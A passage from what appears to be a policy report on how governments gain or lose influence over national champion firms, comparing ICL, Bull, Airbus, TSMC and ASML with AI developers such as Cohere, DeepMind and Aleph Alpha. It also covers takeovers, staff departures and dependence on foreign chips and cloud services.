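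The French state nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982, and owning it proved expensive. The state put in about 11 billion francs of new capital in 1993 and 1994, then sold most of its shares. By 2002 it was lending Bull another €450 million, although it no longer controlled the company. Atos, a French IT services group, bought Bull in 2014. Ten years later Atos was close to collapse under its debts, and the state took a special share in Bull to protect Bull's defence work while negotiating to buy the business.

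On 31 March 2026 Atos (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of Bull to the French state, now the sole shareholder, for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later results. The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations* notes that the business includes supercomputers for nuclear deterrence and employs about 3,000 people. France had also paid to secure the computers behind its nuclear weapons under the Plan Calcul, sixty years earlier.

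The new Bull has started well. In August it won a contract worth about €388 million for a Finnish supercomputer designed mainly for AI, according to *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros* (Rahmoune, 2026). That is more than half of its 2025 revenue. In October it opened a new building at Angers that doubled its production capacity, according to *Supercalculateurs* (Boursorama, 2026). *On ne pouvait pas décaler, comment Bull a reconstruit son usine* (Boero, 2026) puts the cost at €80 million and calls the site Europe's only supercomputer factory. The state can hardly take credit for the contract or the building yet, since it had owned the company for only six months when the building opened.

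As sole owner, the state can appoint Bull's managers and keep the company working for the French military, as it wanted. But even full ownership has not ended the dependence that worried de Gaulle, because the Finnish machine will use accelerators from AMD, an American company. Bull also does not decide whether to release AI models, so we can learn little about AI safety from its return to state ownership.

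### Airbus

Airbus is the usual example of a successful national champion, and Tan and colleagues named their proposed multinational AI company after it. European governments set up Airbus in 1970 because none of their aircraft makers could match American manufacturers alone. It sold few planes until the late 1970s, but it delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

For decades, governments lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft and took repayment from sales, so the company owed little if an aircraft sold poorly. The World Trade Organization found that some of these loans broke its subsidy rules, and in 2019 it let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

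Governments also had real control for a while. When several national companies merged into Airbus's parent, EADS, in 2000, the main shareholders signed a pact that gave France, Germany and Spain vetoes over strategic decisions. In October 2012 Germany blocked a merger with the British defence company BAE Systems, according to World of Aviation. Two months later the governments agreed to give up their vetoes. Tom Enders, the chief executive, had been campaigning to free the company from politics, and FlightGlobal expected the change to reassure ordinary investors.

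Airbus (2012) describes a new shareholding arrangement under which France and Germany would each hold about 12 per cent of the company and Spain about 4 per cent. No shareholder would have a veto, and at least eight of the twelve directors would be independent. Shareholders of EADS, as Airbus was then called, voted on the arrangement in March 2013, along with a buyback of up to 15 per cent of the shares (*Documentation for the Extraordinary General Meeting*, 2013). The three states still own about a quarter of Airbus, far more than Canada owns of Cohere, but they gave up the right to block a strategic decision.

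France and Germany did keep one narrow power over EADS. The company agreed to put its most sensitive military assets into separate "national defence companies", one for each country. Each government has to approve three outside directors of its defence company, and two of those three also sit on the main board. As a result, four of the twelve main directors need a government's approval. A similar design could suit an AI champion, with the state staying out of ordinary business but keeping a say over the unit that handles the most dangerous capabilities.

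None of this determines whether an Airbus is safe to fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves each new type of aircraft, and American and other regulators decide whether to accept it in their own markets. In January 2012, after engineers found cracks inside the wings of A380 superjumbos, EASA ordered airlines to inspect some of the planes, and within weeks it extended the order to all of them. Airbus had maintained that the aircraft were safe. EASA issued the order without owning any Airbus shares, and the three states with vetoes had no part in it.

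A certifier can also fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the regulator grounded the plane in 2019 only after most other countries had. The US government held no shares in Boeing, so the case fits the pattern from Wirecard, where officials protected a company the state did not own.

State ownership did little to stop corruption at Airbus either. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States to settle investigations into bribes that its middlemen had paid to win orders. Some of that conduct dates from before 2013, when the governments still had their vetoes. In 2016 Airbus admitted that it had not properly declared its use of middlemen in applications for export credit, the government guarantees that help foreign airlines buy its planes. Britain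 stopped issuing the guarantees, and France and Germany followed. Airbus reported itself to Britain's Serious Fraud Office, cut back its use of middlemen and replaced much of its top management.

Britain held no shares in Airbus, but it could withhold a service from the company and its prosecutors could act. France owned 11 per cent of Airbus and also prosecuted it. It received about €2.1 billion of the settlement, while its share of the total cost as an owner was roughly €400 million on paper. France therefore gained more from the penalty than it lost as a shareholder, as Lower Saxony did when it fined Volkswagen.

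### TSMC

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, which other companies sell under their own names. It began in 1987 as a spin-off from ITRI, a public Taiwanese research institute, according to ISDP (2025), a Stockholm think tank. The state's Development Fund held 48 per cent of the company at the start, the Taipei Times (2006) reported, and the Dutch company Philips supplied money and technology.

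The fund then sold its shares in stages as the company grew. According to FinanceAsia, it and Philips raised $1.3 billion in August 2005 by selling 3.1 per cent of TSMC to foreign investors, and the fund kept 6.5 per cent. The sale valued TSMC at about $42 billion, and by 2025 the company was worth more than $1 trillion. Taiwan could have made far more money by holding its shares longer, but unlike Britain and France, it did not have to rescue its national champion.

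The holding has barely changed since. TSMC's 2018 annual report puts the fund, now called the National Development Fund, at 6.38 per cent, and its 2024 report lists the fund as a director. A stake of that size cannot outvote the other shareholders, most of whom are foreign. There is no well-known case of the fund's director stopping something the managers wanted to do.

Taiwan's leverage over TSMC comes mainly from law. The company needs official approval for large investments abroad, and the government has barred it from moving its newest production methods to China. The government would keep these powers even if it sold all its shares in the company. It also has leverage because most of TSMC's factories and engineers are in Taiwan and would take many years to move. An AI developer that moved abroad would leave much less behind, particularly if it rents its chips.

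### ASML

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which it builds in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. Philips and another Dutch firm, ASM International, founded it in 1984. Dutch and European research programmes helped pay for its early technology, and it went public in 1995. The Dutch state owns no shares in it.

The Dutch government still decides where ASML may sell its best machines, because exporting them requires a licence. In 2019, under American pressure, it let ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China lapse. From September 2023 it also required licences for some older models, and in January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence it had already granted. ASML's chief executive had argued that such restrictions would push China into building its own machines. The government had real leverage over ASML,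 because it could stop sales the company wanted to make.

Such a licence works much like a release veto, which no known AI investment includes. An official must approve a named product for a named customer before it leaves, and the company commits a crime if it proceeds without approval. The rule stays just as strong when the company raises money elsewhere or a minister pays the last instalment.

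The Dutch example has limits. The Netherlands was partly carrying out American policy, and Washington had its own leverage over ASML because the machines contain American parts. The licences control who may buy the machines, not whether ASML makes them safely. Legal control also did not stop ASML from bargaining. In 2024, after the company suggested it might expand abroad, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters.

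Emergency powers can be harder to sustain than licences. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the government suspended the order in November.

### What separates the five companies

| Company | Commercial result | State holding | Public money after the start | What changed the firm's conduct |
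|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Rescue in 1981; sale to Fujitsu from 1990 | 10.5%, then 25%; none after 1979 | Grants through the 1970s; loan guarantee in 1981 | Conditions on grants; probably the guarantee |
| Bull | Repeated losses and rescues; new orders in 2026 | Full from 1982, then sold; full again since 2026 | Capital, loans and a purchase for up to €404 million | Ownership, for defence supply |
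| Airbus | Largest airliner maker | Vetoes until 2013; about a quarter of the shares now | Repayable loans for decades | Aviation regulators, prosecutors and export credit agencies |
| TSMC | Leading maker of advanced chips | 48% in 1987; 6.38% in the 2018 report | The state mostly sold shares | Rules on foreign investment and technology |
| ASML | Only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | None | Research support; €2.5 billion for its region | Export licences |

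Governments tend to sell their shares in strong companies and buy into struggling ones. Britain sold its ICL shares in 1979 because the company looked strong, and France bought Bull because its owner looked weak. A low state holding is therefore partly a result of success, which makes it hard to conclude that champions do better because the state owns less.

How easily customers could replace a champion's technology explains more. Chip designers need TSMC, chipmakers need ASML, and most airlines want two suppliers of large jets so that neither can dictate prices. ICL's machines had plenty of substitutes, and Benn told Parliament that the company would be one-twentieth the size of IBM.

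Foreign sales are a less certain explanation. Airbus, TSMC and ASML all sell mainly abroad, to customers who have no patriotic reason to buy. ICL's main market was British government agencies and retailers, but an MP said in 1981 that it exported half its output and suffered when the pound was high. Exports may have been a sign of good products more than a cause of them.

Patience also mattered, though it is easy to confuse with repeated rescue. The governments behind Airbus lent money for new aircraft on terms that allowed a long time for repayment. ICL's support came in short packages, and in 1973 ministers promised that the current one would be the last. British ministers stayed involved for thirteen years anyway, without a plan for such a long commitment.

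When these governments made a company act against its wishes, they mostly relied on legal powers or on services the company needed. Germany's veto over the BAE merger is the main exception, and it concerned jobs and national influence rather than safety. No shareholder government is known to have made any of the five companies act more safely.

### What research on industrial policy adds

Economists used to be sceptical of attempts to pick winners, but many are now less so. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik review recent studies and find better results from industrial policy than older work did, largely because researchers now have better ways to separate the effect of a policy from the reasons governments adopted it. For example, governments often support industries that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison makes the support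 look useless. This problem arises with both ICL and Bull.

In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Lane studied South Korea's push into heavy industry and chemicals from 1973 to 1979. The industries the government chose grew faster than other manufacturing, and they kept their advantage after the support ended. That supports the case for long-term funding. But Korea was copying industries that already existed abroad, whose technology changed slowly enough to learn. Its government also supported whole industries rather than one company in each.

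Subsidies seem to work better when the supported firms compete with each other. In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies to Chinese industrial firms between 1998 and 2007 did more for productivity where competition was stronger or where officials spread the money across firms. South Korea's AI contest is closer to these conditions than Canada's single purchase.

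*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019), by Chiara Criscuolo, Ralf Martin, Henry Overman and John Van Reenen, is more relevant to leverage. It uses changes in EU rules on which areas could receive British investment grants to estimate the grants' effects. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing jobs in an area by about 10 per cent, but all of the increase came from small firms, while large companies took the money and did no more than they would have without it.

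If AI companies behave in the same way, a government should expect to influence a start-up more than a company as large as Cohere. Britain might then gain more influence from its small investments than Canada does from its much larger one, although a start-up's models would probably contribute less to the risk.

All this research measures jobs, output and productivity. It can suggest when public money changes what a firm does, but it does not test whether ministers can steer a firm towards safety.

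### Where AI differs

The biggest difference between earlier national champions and AI champions is how long they have to produce a competitive product. ICL started planning its new range of computers in 1968 and launched it in 1974. Leading AI developers now replace their best models within months, so a champion that took six years would miss many generations. Airbus had more time because airliners change slowly and a good design can sell for thirty years.

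Costs also rise much faster. The £17 million that Benn offered ICL covered a large part of its research for several years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a leading AI model had been growing about 2.4 times a year. If that continued, the price of one training run today would cover about 7 per cent of one three years later. A government that wanted a frontier developer would have to keep raising its contributions, which would give it new chances to set conditions but also more to lose by cancelling.

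Aviation safety rules are hard to copy directly for the same reason. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and the approved design then stays largely fixed, so regulators can study it closely. An AI testing institute may have two weeks, and the developer can change the model the day after release. If regulators later find a fault, they can ground every aircraft of that type. A government could have a hosted model switched off just as quickly, but not an open-weight one.

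Export licensing carries over to AI only in part, because a trained model can cross a border as a file, whereas an ASML machine fills several cargo planes and needs the company's engineers to keep it running. Licensing works better when the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet, as with Fable 5.

AI customers can also switch suppliers more easily than ICL's customers could. British departments could not drop ICL in 1981 because their records and programs ran on its machines, so even a minister who disliked subsidies had to help the company. A ministry can usually move from one language model to another far more cheaply, so a government is less likely to have to rescue an AI champion to keep its own offices working. But foreign customers can replace the champion just as easily, so it will have trouble becoming as indispensable as TSMC or ASML.

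## Whether influence survives a sale or the loss of key staff

British ministers let Fujitsu take over the computer maker ICL eleven years after selling the state's shares in it. An AI company is easier to take over than a computer maker, because most of its value lies in a few hundred people and the models they have trained. A government with a say over testing can lose that say when the company is sold, or when the people who build the models leave for another employer.

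### DeepMind's private promises

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government owned no part of it and did not intervene, so the founders negotiated their own safety terms. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named, and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, because they didn't want one company to control the most powerful systems they might build. Google refused, and in 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

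A smaller safeguard also ended. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its health work, after critics objected to its use of London hospital records. The panel closed when Google absorbed the health team in 2018.

The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed. Afterwards they could protest or resign, but no regulator was responsible for enforcing a private agreement. Britain never tried to get safety terms of its own, so the case is better evidence about founders' promises than about state influence. If the government had signed a testing contract with DeepMind, Google would have acquired the contract along with the company.

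### Arm's five years

Britain did get commitments when SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British staff within five years. The Takeover Panel, which polices bids for listed British companies, could ask a court to enforce these promises. Enforcement mattered because Kraft had said it would keep a Cadbury factory near Bristol open, then dropped the plan in 2010, soon after winning control.

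SoftBank kept its promises, and by the time they expired in September 2021, Arm had about 3,500 people in Britain, roughly twice as many as at the sale. Six months later, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its staff worldwide, with most of the losses in Britain and the United States. In 2023 it listed its shares in New York, although several prime ministers had lobbied for London. Its headquarters is still in Cambridge.

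SoftBank's promises covered only what ministers had thought to ask for. In 2018, well before the five years were up, they did not prevent it from selling a majority of Arm's Chinese business to investors in China.

Regulators, rather than SoftBank's promises, stopped the next sale of Arm. Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $40 billion in September 2020. The British government ordered a national security review, competition authorities in several countries raised objections, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued. Nvidia dropped the deal in February 2022, after SoftBank's promises had lapsed.

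### Element AI

Yoshua Bengio helped found Element AI, a Montreal company, in 2016. The Quebec government and the province's public pension manager joined its C$200 million funding round in 2019. ServiceNow, a Californian software company, agreed to buy it the following year for a reported US$230 million, less than Element AI had raised in total. ServiceNow kept most of the technical staff and wound down the work for existing customers.

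Canada's foreign investment law required a review of economic benefits only for much larger purchases, above about C$1.6 billion for most American buyers. Ministers could have reviewed the deal on national security grounds, whatever its size, but they let it through. If they had blocked it, the company would still have been short of money, and they would probably have had to fund it themselves. A state shareholder's veto over a sale gives it less influence when the company has no other way to survive.

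Much of the team stayed in Montreal under its new owner. In 2023 ServiceNow's researchers and the AI platform Hugging Face led the release of StarCoder, an open-weight model that writes code. The release may have been sensible, but Canadian public investors no longer had any say in it.

### What Germany kept of Aleph Alpha

Germany defended the interests of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, in the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The company later moved from building its own large models towards helping clients use other companies' models, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. In April 2026 it agreed to join Cohere. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, Mukherjee and Pasquini reported, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt.

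The German government treated the merger as a success. It had reportedly supported the talks and planned to become a key customer (heise online, *A political marriage?*). In a May speech published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the digital ministry cited the merger as evidence that its support for European AI was working well.

Germany's position seems to have improved during the negotiations. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* described a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By September, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reported a plan for joint headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with Heidelberg remaining a research centre. Samuel Weinbach, one of Aleph Alpha's two founders, would become chief research officer of the combined company, and Ilhan Scheer, its co-chief executive, would become chief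 operating officer. The deal still needed regulators' approval.

Then in November the government said it would buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, reports that the finance ministry had approved the purchase, which carries extensive special rights. The digital ministry spoke of "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty. Cohere has committed to strengthening German competitiveness in AI and securing jobs, research and investment in the country. The ministry did not mention testing, security or releases. It is also considering a larger stake.

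As with US Steel, a government has obtained special rights for almost no money, and again those rights seem to concern the national economy. It isn't clear from the published summary whether Germany could veto a sale of Cohere.

Germany could do more for safety as a customer. The Next Web put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million, so a German contract worth $24 million a year would equal a tenth of it. Officials could refuse to renew until Cohere had finished agreed tests. This influence would survive a change of owner, since any buyer would want the revenue, but it might cover only the versions that German agencies use.

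Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is a less certain source of influence. It was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and committed €500 million to Cohere's new funding round, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). If all of that became ordinary shares, Schwarz would get about 2 per cent of Cohere at the October valuation, on top of whatever it receives for its Aleph Alpha shares. Cohere will also offer its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service, which gives Schwarz reasons to care where Cohere's customers keep their data. But Schwarz answers to its own owners, and a delayed release could reduce its sales.

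Other assurances are vaguer. Cohere's finance chief promised to use European infrastructure and to maintain Europe's sovereignty requirements, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026). heise online's *Oh, How Nice It Is With Canada* noted that no standard rules for such assurances existed when the companies announced the merger. The alliance between the German and Canadian governments may last longer, because it doesn't depend on who owns Cohere. It covers AI security, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and the two countries could use it to agree on common tests for Cohere's models.

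### Ways to stop or condition a sale

Investment screening lets a government block purchases by foreign buyers or attach conditions to them. Under a British law in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also undo completed deals. In November 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before.

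If that law had existed in 2014, ministers could have reviewed Google's purchase of DeepMind. They would have needed a national security reason for any conditions, and a requirement to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons might have qualified. Britain would also have had to impose that requirement on a company from its closest ally.

A golden share can give a government a veto over a sale without a separate review. But the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares since 2002 because they deterred investors from other countries.

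Ordinary shares offer much less protection. Venture investors often sign "drag-along" clauses, which let a large majority of shareholders force the rest to join a sale. Canada says it invested in Cohere on commercial terms, so it may have accepted such a clause, though the agreement is confidential. Even if a state remains a shareholder, a takeover can leave it with a tiny stake in a much bigger company. Germany bought about 23 per cent of the vaccine maker CureVac in 2020. After BioNTech took over CureVac in 2025, the German state held 0.6 per cent of BioNTech, according to the Bundestag's *Bund hält 0,6 Prozent an BioNTech* (2026).

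Canada has relied on Cohere's promise about its location, which Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*, describes as a promise to "stay Canadian". Cohere could keep that promise after a foreign takeover, just as Arm stayed in Cambridge under a Japanese owner.

| | Arm after the 2016 sale | Cohere after the 2026 investment |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promises | SoftBank, the buyer | Cohere itself |
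| Headquarters | In Cambridge for five years | In Canada, no published end date |
| Jobs | At least double the British staff in five years | At least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 |
| Safety | Nothing | Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Enforcement | Takeover Panel, through the courts | Not published |

Cohere has made broader promises than SoftBank did about Arm, and Cohere's promise about headquarters may last longer. But SoftBank's promises were easier to enforce, because an outside body could take the company to court.

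### China and the sale of Manus

China has gone furthest to stop a sale. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and coding, for more than $2 billion. The company had moved to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Chinese officials opened an inquiry anyway, and the following spring they blocked the deal on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reportedly ordered the reversal, according to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*.

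Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product. Manus's founders were then seeking $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, Mullick (2026) reported in *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* that the original investors planned to pay $2 billion. On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence and warned that some users would lose data. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called it a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border deal.

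Beijing did this without any known shareholding. It had legal power over people and technology that came from China, and in March the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the review. Meta also had good reason to comply, because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

A government can have a great deal of leverage over a sale without using it for safety. The Manus order decided who owned the company, but there is no public sign that Chinese officials asked for better testing of its agents, which can act on a user's behalf and could do harm if they malfunctioned.

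### Hiring the team without buying the company

A large company can get most of what it wants from a smaller one without a takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, a Californian AI developer, about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Inflection's shareholders received much of the money and still owned the company, but it had lost its research team.

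Merger and investment rules can miss deals in which one company licenses another's technology and hires its staff, because the rules usually cover purchases of shares or votes. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, since a team and its know-how can amount to a business, and then cleared it. Germany's cartel office also thought the deal amounted to a merger, but it had no jurisdiction because Inflection did little business in Germany. British ministers can examine a technology licence under the investment law, but the buyer doesn't have to notify them, and staff don't need permission to change jobs.

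Public money has already gone to companies that later lost key staff to other chip companies. In June 2025 AMD hired the engineers of Untether AI, a Toronto chip designer whose investors included the manager of Canada's public pension plan, and Untether closed. In February 2025 Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to the American chip company Groq. Ten months later Nvidia, Groq's biggest competitor, agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Saudi Arabia still had its contract with Groq after the founder left.

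These were chip companies, and neither Cohere nor Mistral has lost its team this way. If Cohere did, Canada would still have its shares and Cohere's promises. The company might even keep its Toronto headquarters and go on working with the safety institute, but it would have no new models to send for testing. A government could guard against this by making a company repay public money if it licenses its main models to a competitor or loses most of its research staff.

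### Departures and travel limits

Champions also lose senior staff one at a time. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's co-founder and its public face during the AI Act negotiations, stepped down as chief executive before the merger. Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's research arm, left in August 2025 and started her own company. That same month, Cohere hired Joelle Pineau, formerly Meta's head of AI research, so champions can also attract senior people.

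SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 78 per cent of DeepMind's staff stayed at least two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, found that top researchers had become less mobile, with 42 per cent working outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 per cent in 2019. Neither source looks at state-backed companies separately, so they cannot show whether public money helps to keep staff.

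A departure matters for safety when a commitment depends on one person. If a research chief sends models to the safety institute early because he thinks it wise, his successor may wait until the contract requires it. Ontario, where Cohere is based, has banned most non-compete clauses since 2021, although executives are exempt. Canada therefore has few legal ways to keep researchers at Cohere, and higher pay would be a better way to retain them.

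China has reportedly restricted travel instead. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. These limits take away a basic freedom from people whom nobody has accused of a crime. They may also make AI less safe, because researchers who cannot travel miss chances to compare evidence about dangerous models with colleagues abroad, and employees cannot go somewhere safer to report a danger.

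### What a new owner would have to honour

A company's existing contracts stay in force when its shares are sold. If the company has promised a government three weeks of testing before each release, it must still keep that promise under the new owner. Another company that only hires its staff and licenses its models takes on none of those duties.

| Safety commitment | If someone buys the company | If a rival hires the team |
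|---|---|---|
| Law covering every developer that sells in the country | Still applies | Applies to the rival if it sells there |
| Golden share with a veto over releases | Still applies unless the state gives it up | Stays with the old company |
| Testing contract with the company | Still applies until it expires | Stays with the old company |
| Conditions that the state set for the buyer | Bind that buyer, often for a few years | Rarely arise |
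| Board seat or ordinary shareholder rights | End if the state has to sell | Stay with the old company |
| Voluntary code, ethics board or internal safety framework | Lasts as long as the new owner wants | Lasts as long as the rival wants |

A contract that survives a sale may still be cheap to break, and a new owner with no ties to the country would have less to lose politically by breaking it. If Cohere's promise to keep working with the Canadian institute is part of a binding agreement, it would pass to a buyer, but the buyer would be held only to its loose wording.

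## Who controls the chips and cloud services that champions depend on

A national champion can keep its owners, headquarters and researchers and still be unable to train its next model if a foreign supplier cuts off its chips. Cohere has promised to stay in Canada, but that promise doesn't bind the American companies that design the chips it uses and run the data centre Ottawa helped fund.

### From chip design to finished model

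Several companies handle an AI chip before a developer can use it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips but has no factories, so it pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. A server maker such as Dell builds them into racks of computers. A data center operator provides the building, power and cooling, and a cloud company rents out time on the computers, though one firm often does both. The developer uses that time for training, which sets the model's internal values, or weights. It later needs more time for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users.

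| Step | Typical suppliers | Who could cut a champion off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | The designer, or the US government through export licences |
| Manufacture | TSMC | TSMC, Taiwan, or the US government, because the factories use American technology |
| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | The maker or its government, though other makers could step in |
| Data centre | CoreWeave, Bell | The operator, the landlord or the country where the building stands |
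| Cloud service | Amazon, Oracle, Google | The provider or its government |
| Model built by someone else | Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, models that run on the developer's servers | The developer or its government, but only while the model runs on the developer's servers |

The US government can intervene at almost every step of the supply chain, because it can regulate both American suppliers and foreign factories that use American technology. Other governments control one step each, as the Dutch government does through export licences for ASML's machines.

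### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The best count of this dependence is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS updated in August 2026. It lists the budget, sponsor, equipment and partners of each project announced since 2023, based on public sources. The 184 projects span 67 countries and the European Union.

The figures on partners leave out data projects. Of the more than 170 infrastructure and model projects, over three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of the projects have a disclosed US partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, or roughly fifty.

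These figures count projects regardless of size, so a French supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips counts as much as Abu Dhabi's state cloud with more than 4,000 from Nvidia. A "partner" can be a chip supplier or a consultancy. The index also depends on what governments disclose, and some entries, including a Spanish health project and one at the University of Cape Town, list no chip. Nvidia's true share is therefore probably higher than 45 per cent.

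Some evidence suggests that governments are finding more suppliers at home. Between April and August the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. But projects without a foreign partner can still use foreign technology. The index lists only Korean partners for SK Telecom's state-funded model, yet the consortium trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

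Countries are becoming less dependent on foreign models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that models trained without a foreign base now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects. They are all far behind the frontier, but their number has roughly doubled every year because governments fear losing access to foreign models. Most of the other projects that name a starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one, although projects in five countries now use Alibaba's Qwen.

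### Cohere's data centre in Ontario

Cohere used to train its models on American cloud services such as Google's because it couldn't get enough compute in Canada. Ottawa's C$240 million grant was meant to change that. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that Cohere would use the money to buy computing time rather than build a data centre. CoreWeave, a cloud company from New Jersey, built the centre in Cambridge, Ontario, and runs it. Cohere is the "anchor tenant", the large customer whose commitment justifies the construction. The industry department, ISED, confirms in *Strategic Response Fund* that Cohere does not operate the facility.

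Some Canadian data-centre companies complained that public money was helping an American rival. A senior official told Hemmadi that Cohere had chosen the operator, and that only Cohere was big enough to persuade a cloud company to build in Canada. The official expected future grants to go to Canadian suppliers of compute. The building may also be foreign-owned. Baxtel's directory entry *CoreWeave* links it to a private equity firm with offices in New York and London.

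Nvidia says Cohere uses its chips through CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has also invested, according to The Logic. Nvidia was already a shareholder in Cohere when Ottawa made the grant, and in October it invested again alongside the Canadian government. If half of the C$1.7 billion that Cohere has promised to spend on computing infrastructure in Canada went to Nvidia chips, Nvidia would receive C$850 million from a firm it partly owns.

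Nvidia both supplies Cohere and owns shares in it. These interests mostly coincide, because Nvidia gains when Cohere grows and buys more chips, and neither gives it much reason to ask for longer safety testing. Nvidia has the most influence over Cohere as a supplier, because it can decide who gets scarce chips first. BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* lists AMD among Cohere's other investors, so Cohere may be able to buy chips from AMD instead, but AMD is also American.

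The US government could also restrict the supply. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July notice in the Federal Register, says that US rules require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department currently enforces this only for certain countries and for companies based in, or with parent companies in, places such as China. Canada's exemption rests on guidance that this or a later administration could withdraw.

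If Ottawa wanted to stop Cohere from releasing a model before the safety institute finished testing it, officials could not simply ask CoreWeave to suspend Cohere's computing time, because CoreWeave's customer is Cohere. Parliament could pass a law covering data centres in Canada, but that would have been little use when Cohere trained its models in the United States. The grant therefore gave Canada some legal reach over the computers, but the company that can switch them off is CoreWeave, which has to obey US law.

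US law also affects the security of what Cohere stores there. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever it keeps them. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds limits what the provider can hand over.

Cohere has since arranged to use more Canadian infrastructure. *Cohere turns to Bell's AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company agreed to run its tools for government and business customers at a Bell data centre in Merritt, British Columbia. A division of a Vancouver company will operate the computers and the Montreal firm Hypertec will supply the servers, so the chips are the only major American part.

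The new capacity will be about 6.5 megawatts. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) equates a gigawatt of compute with roughly 500,000 chips, which suggests that Merritt could run about 3,000, twice as many as SK Telecom's consortium used. That would be enough to serve customers and train a respectable model, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model.

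Ottawa could get more control from a supercomputer of its own. It has set aside up to C$705 million for a Canadian-owned one, mainly for research and innovation. If the government let companies train AI models there, it could require safety testing for access and cut off companies that refused.

### What Washington asked of the Gulf champions

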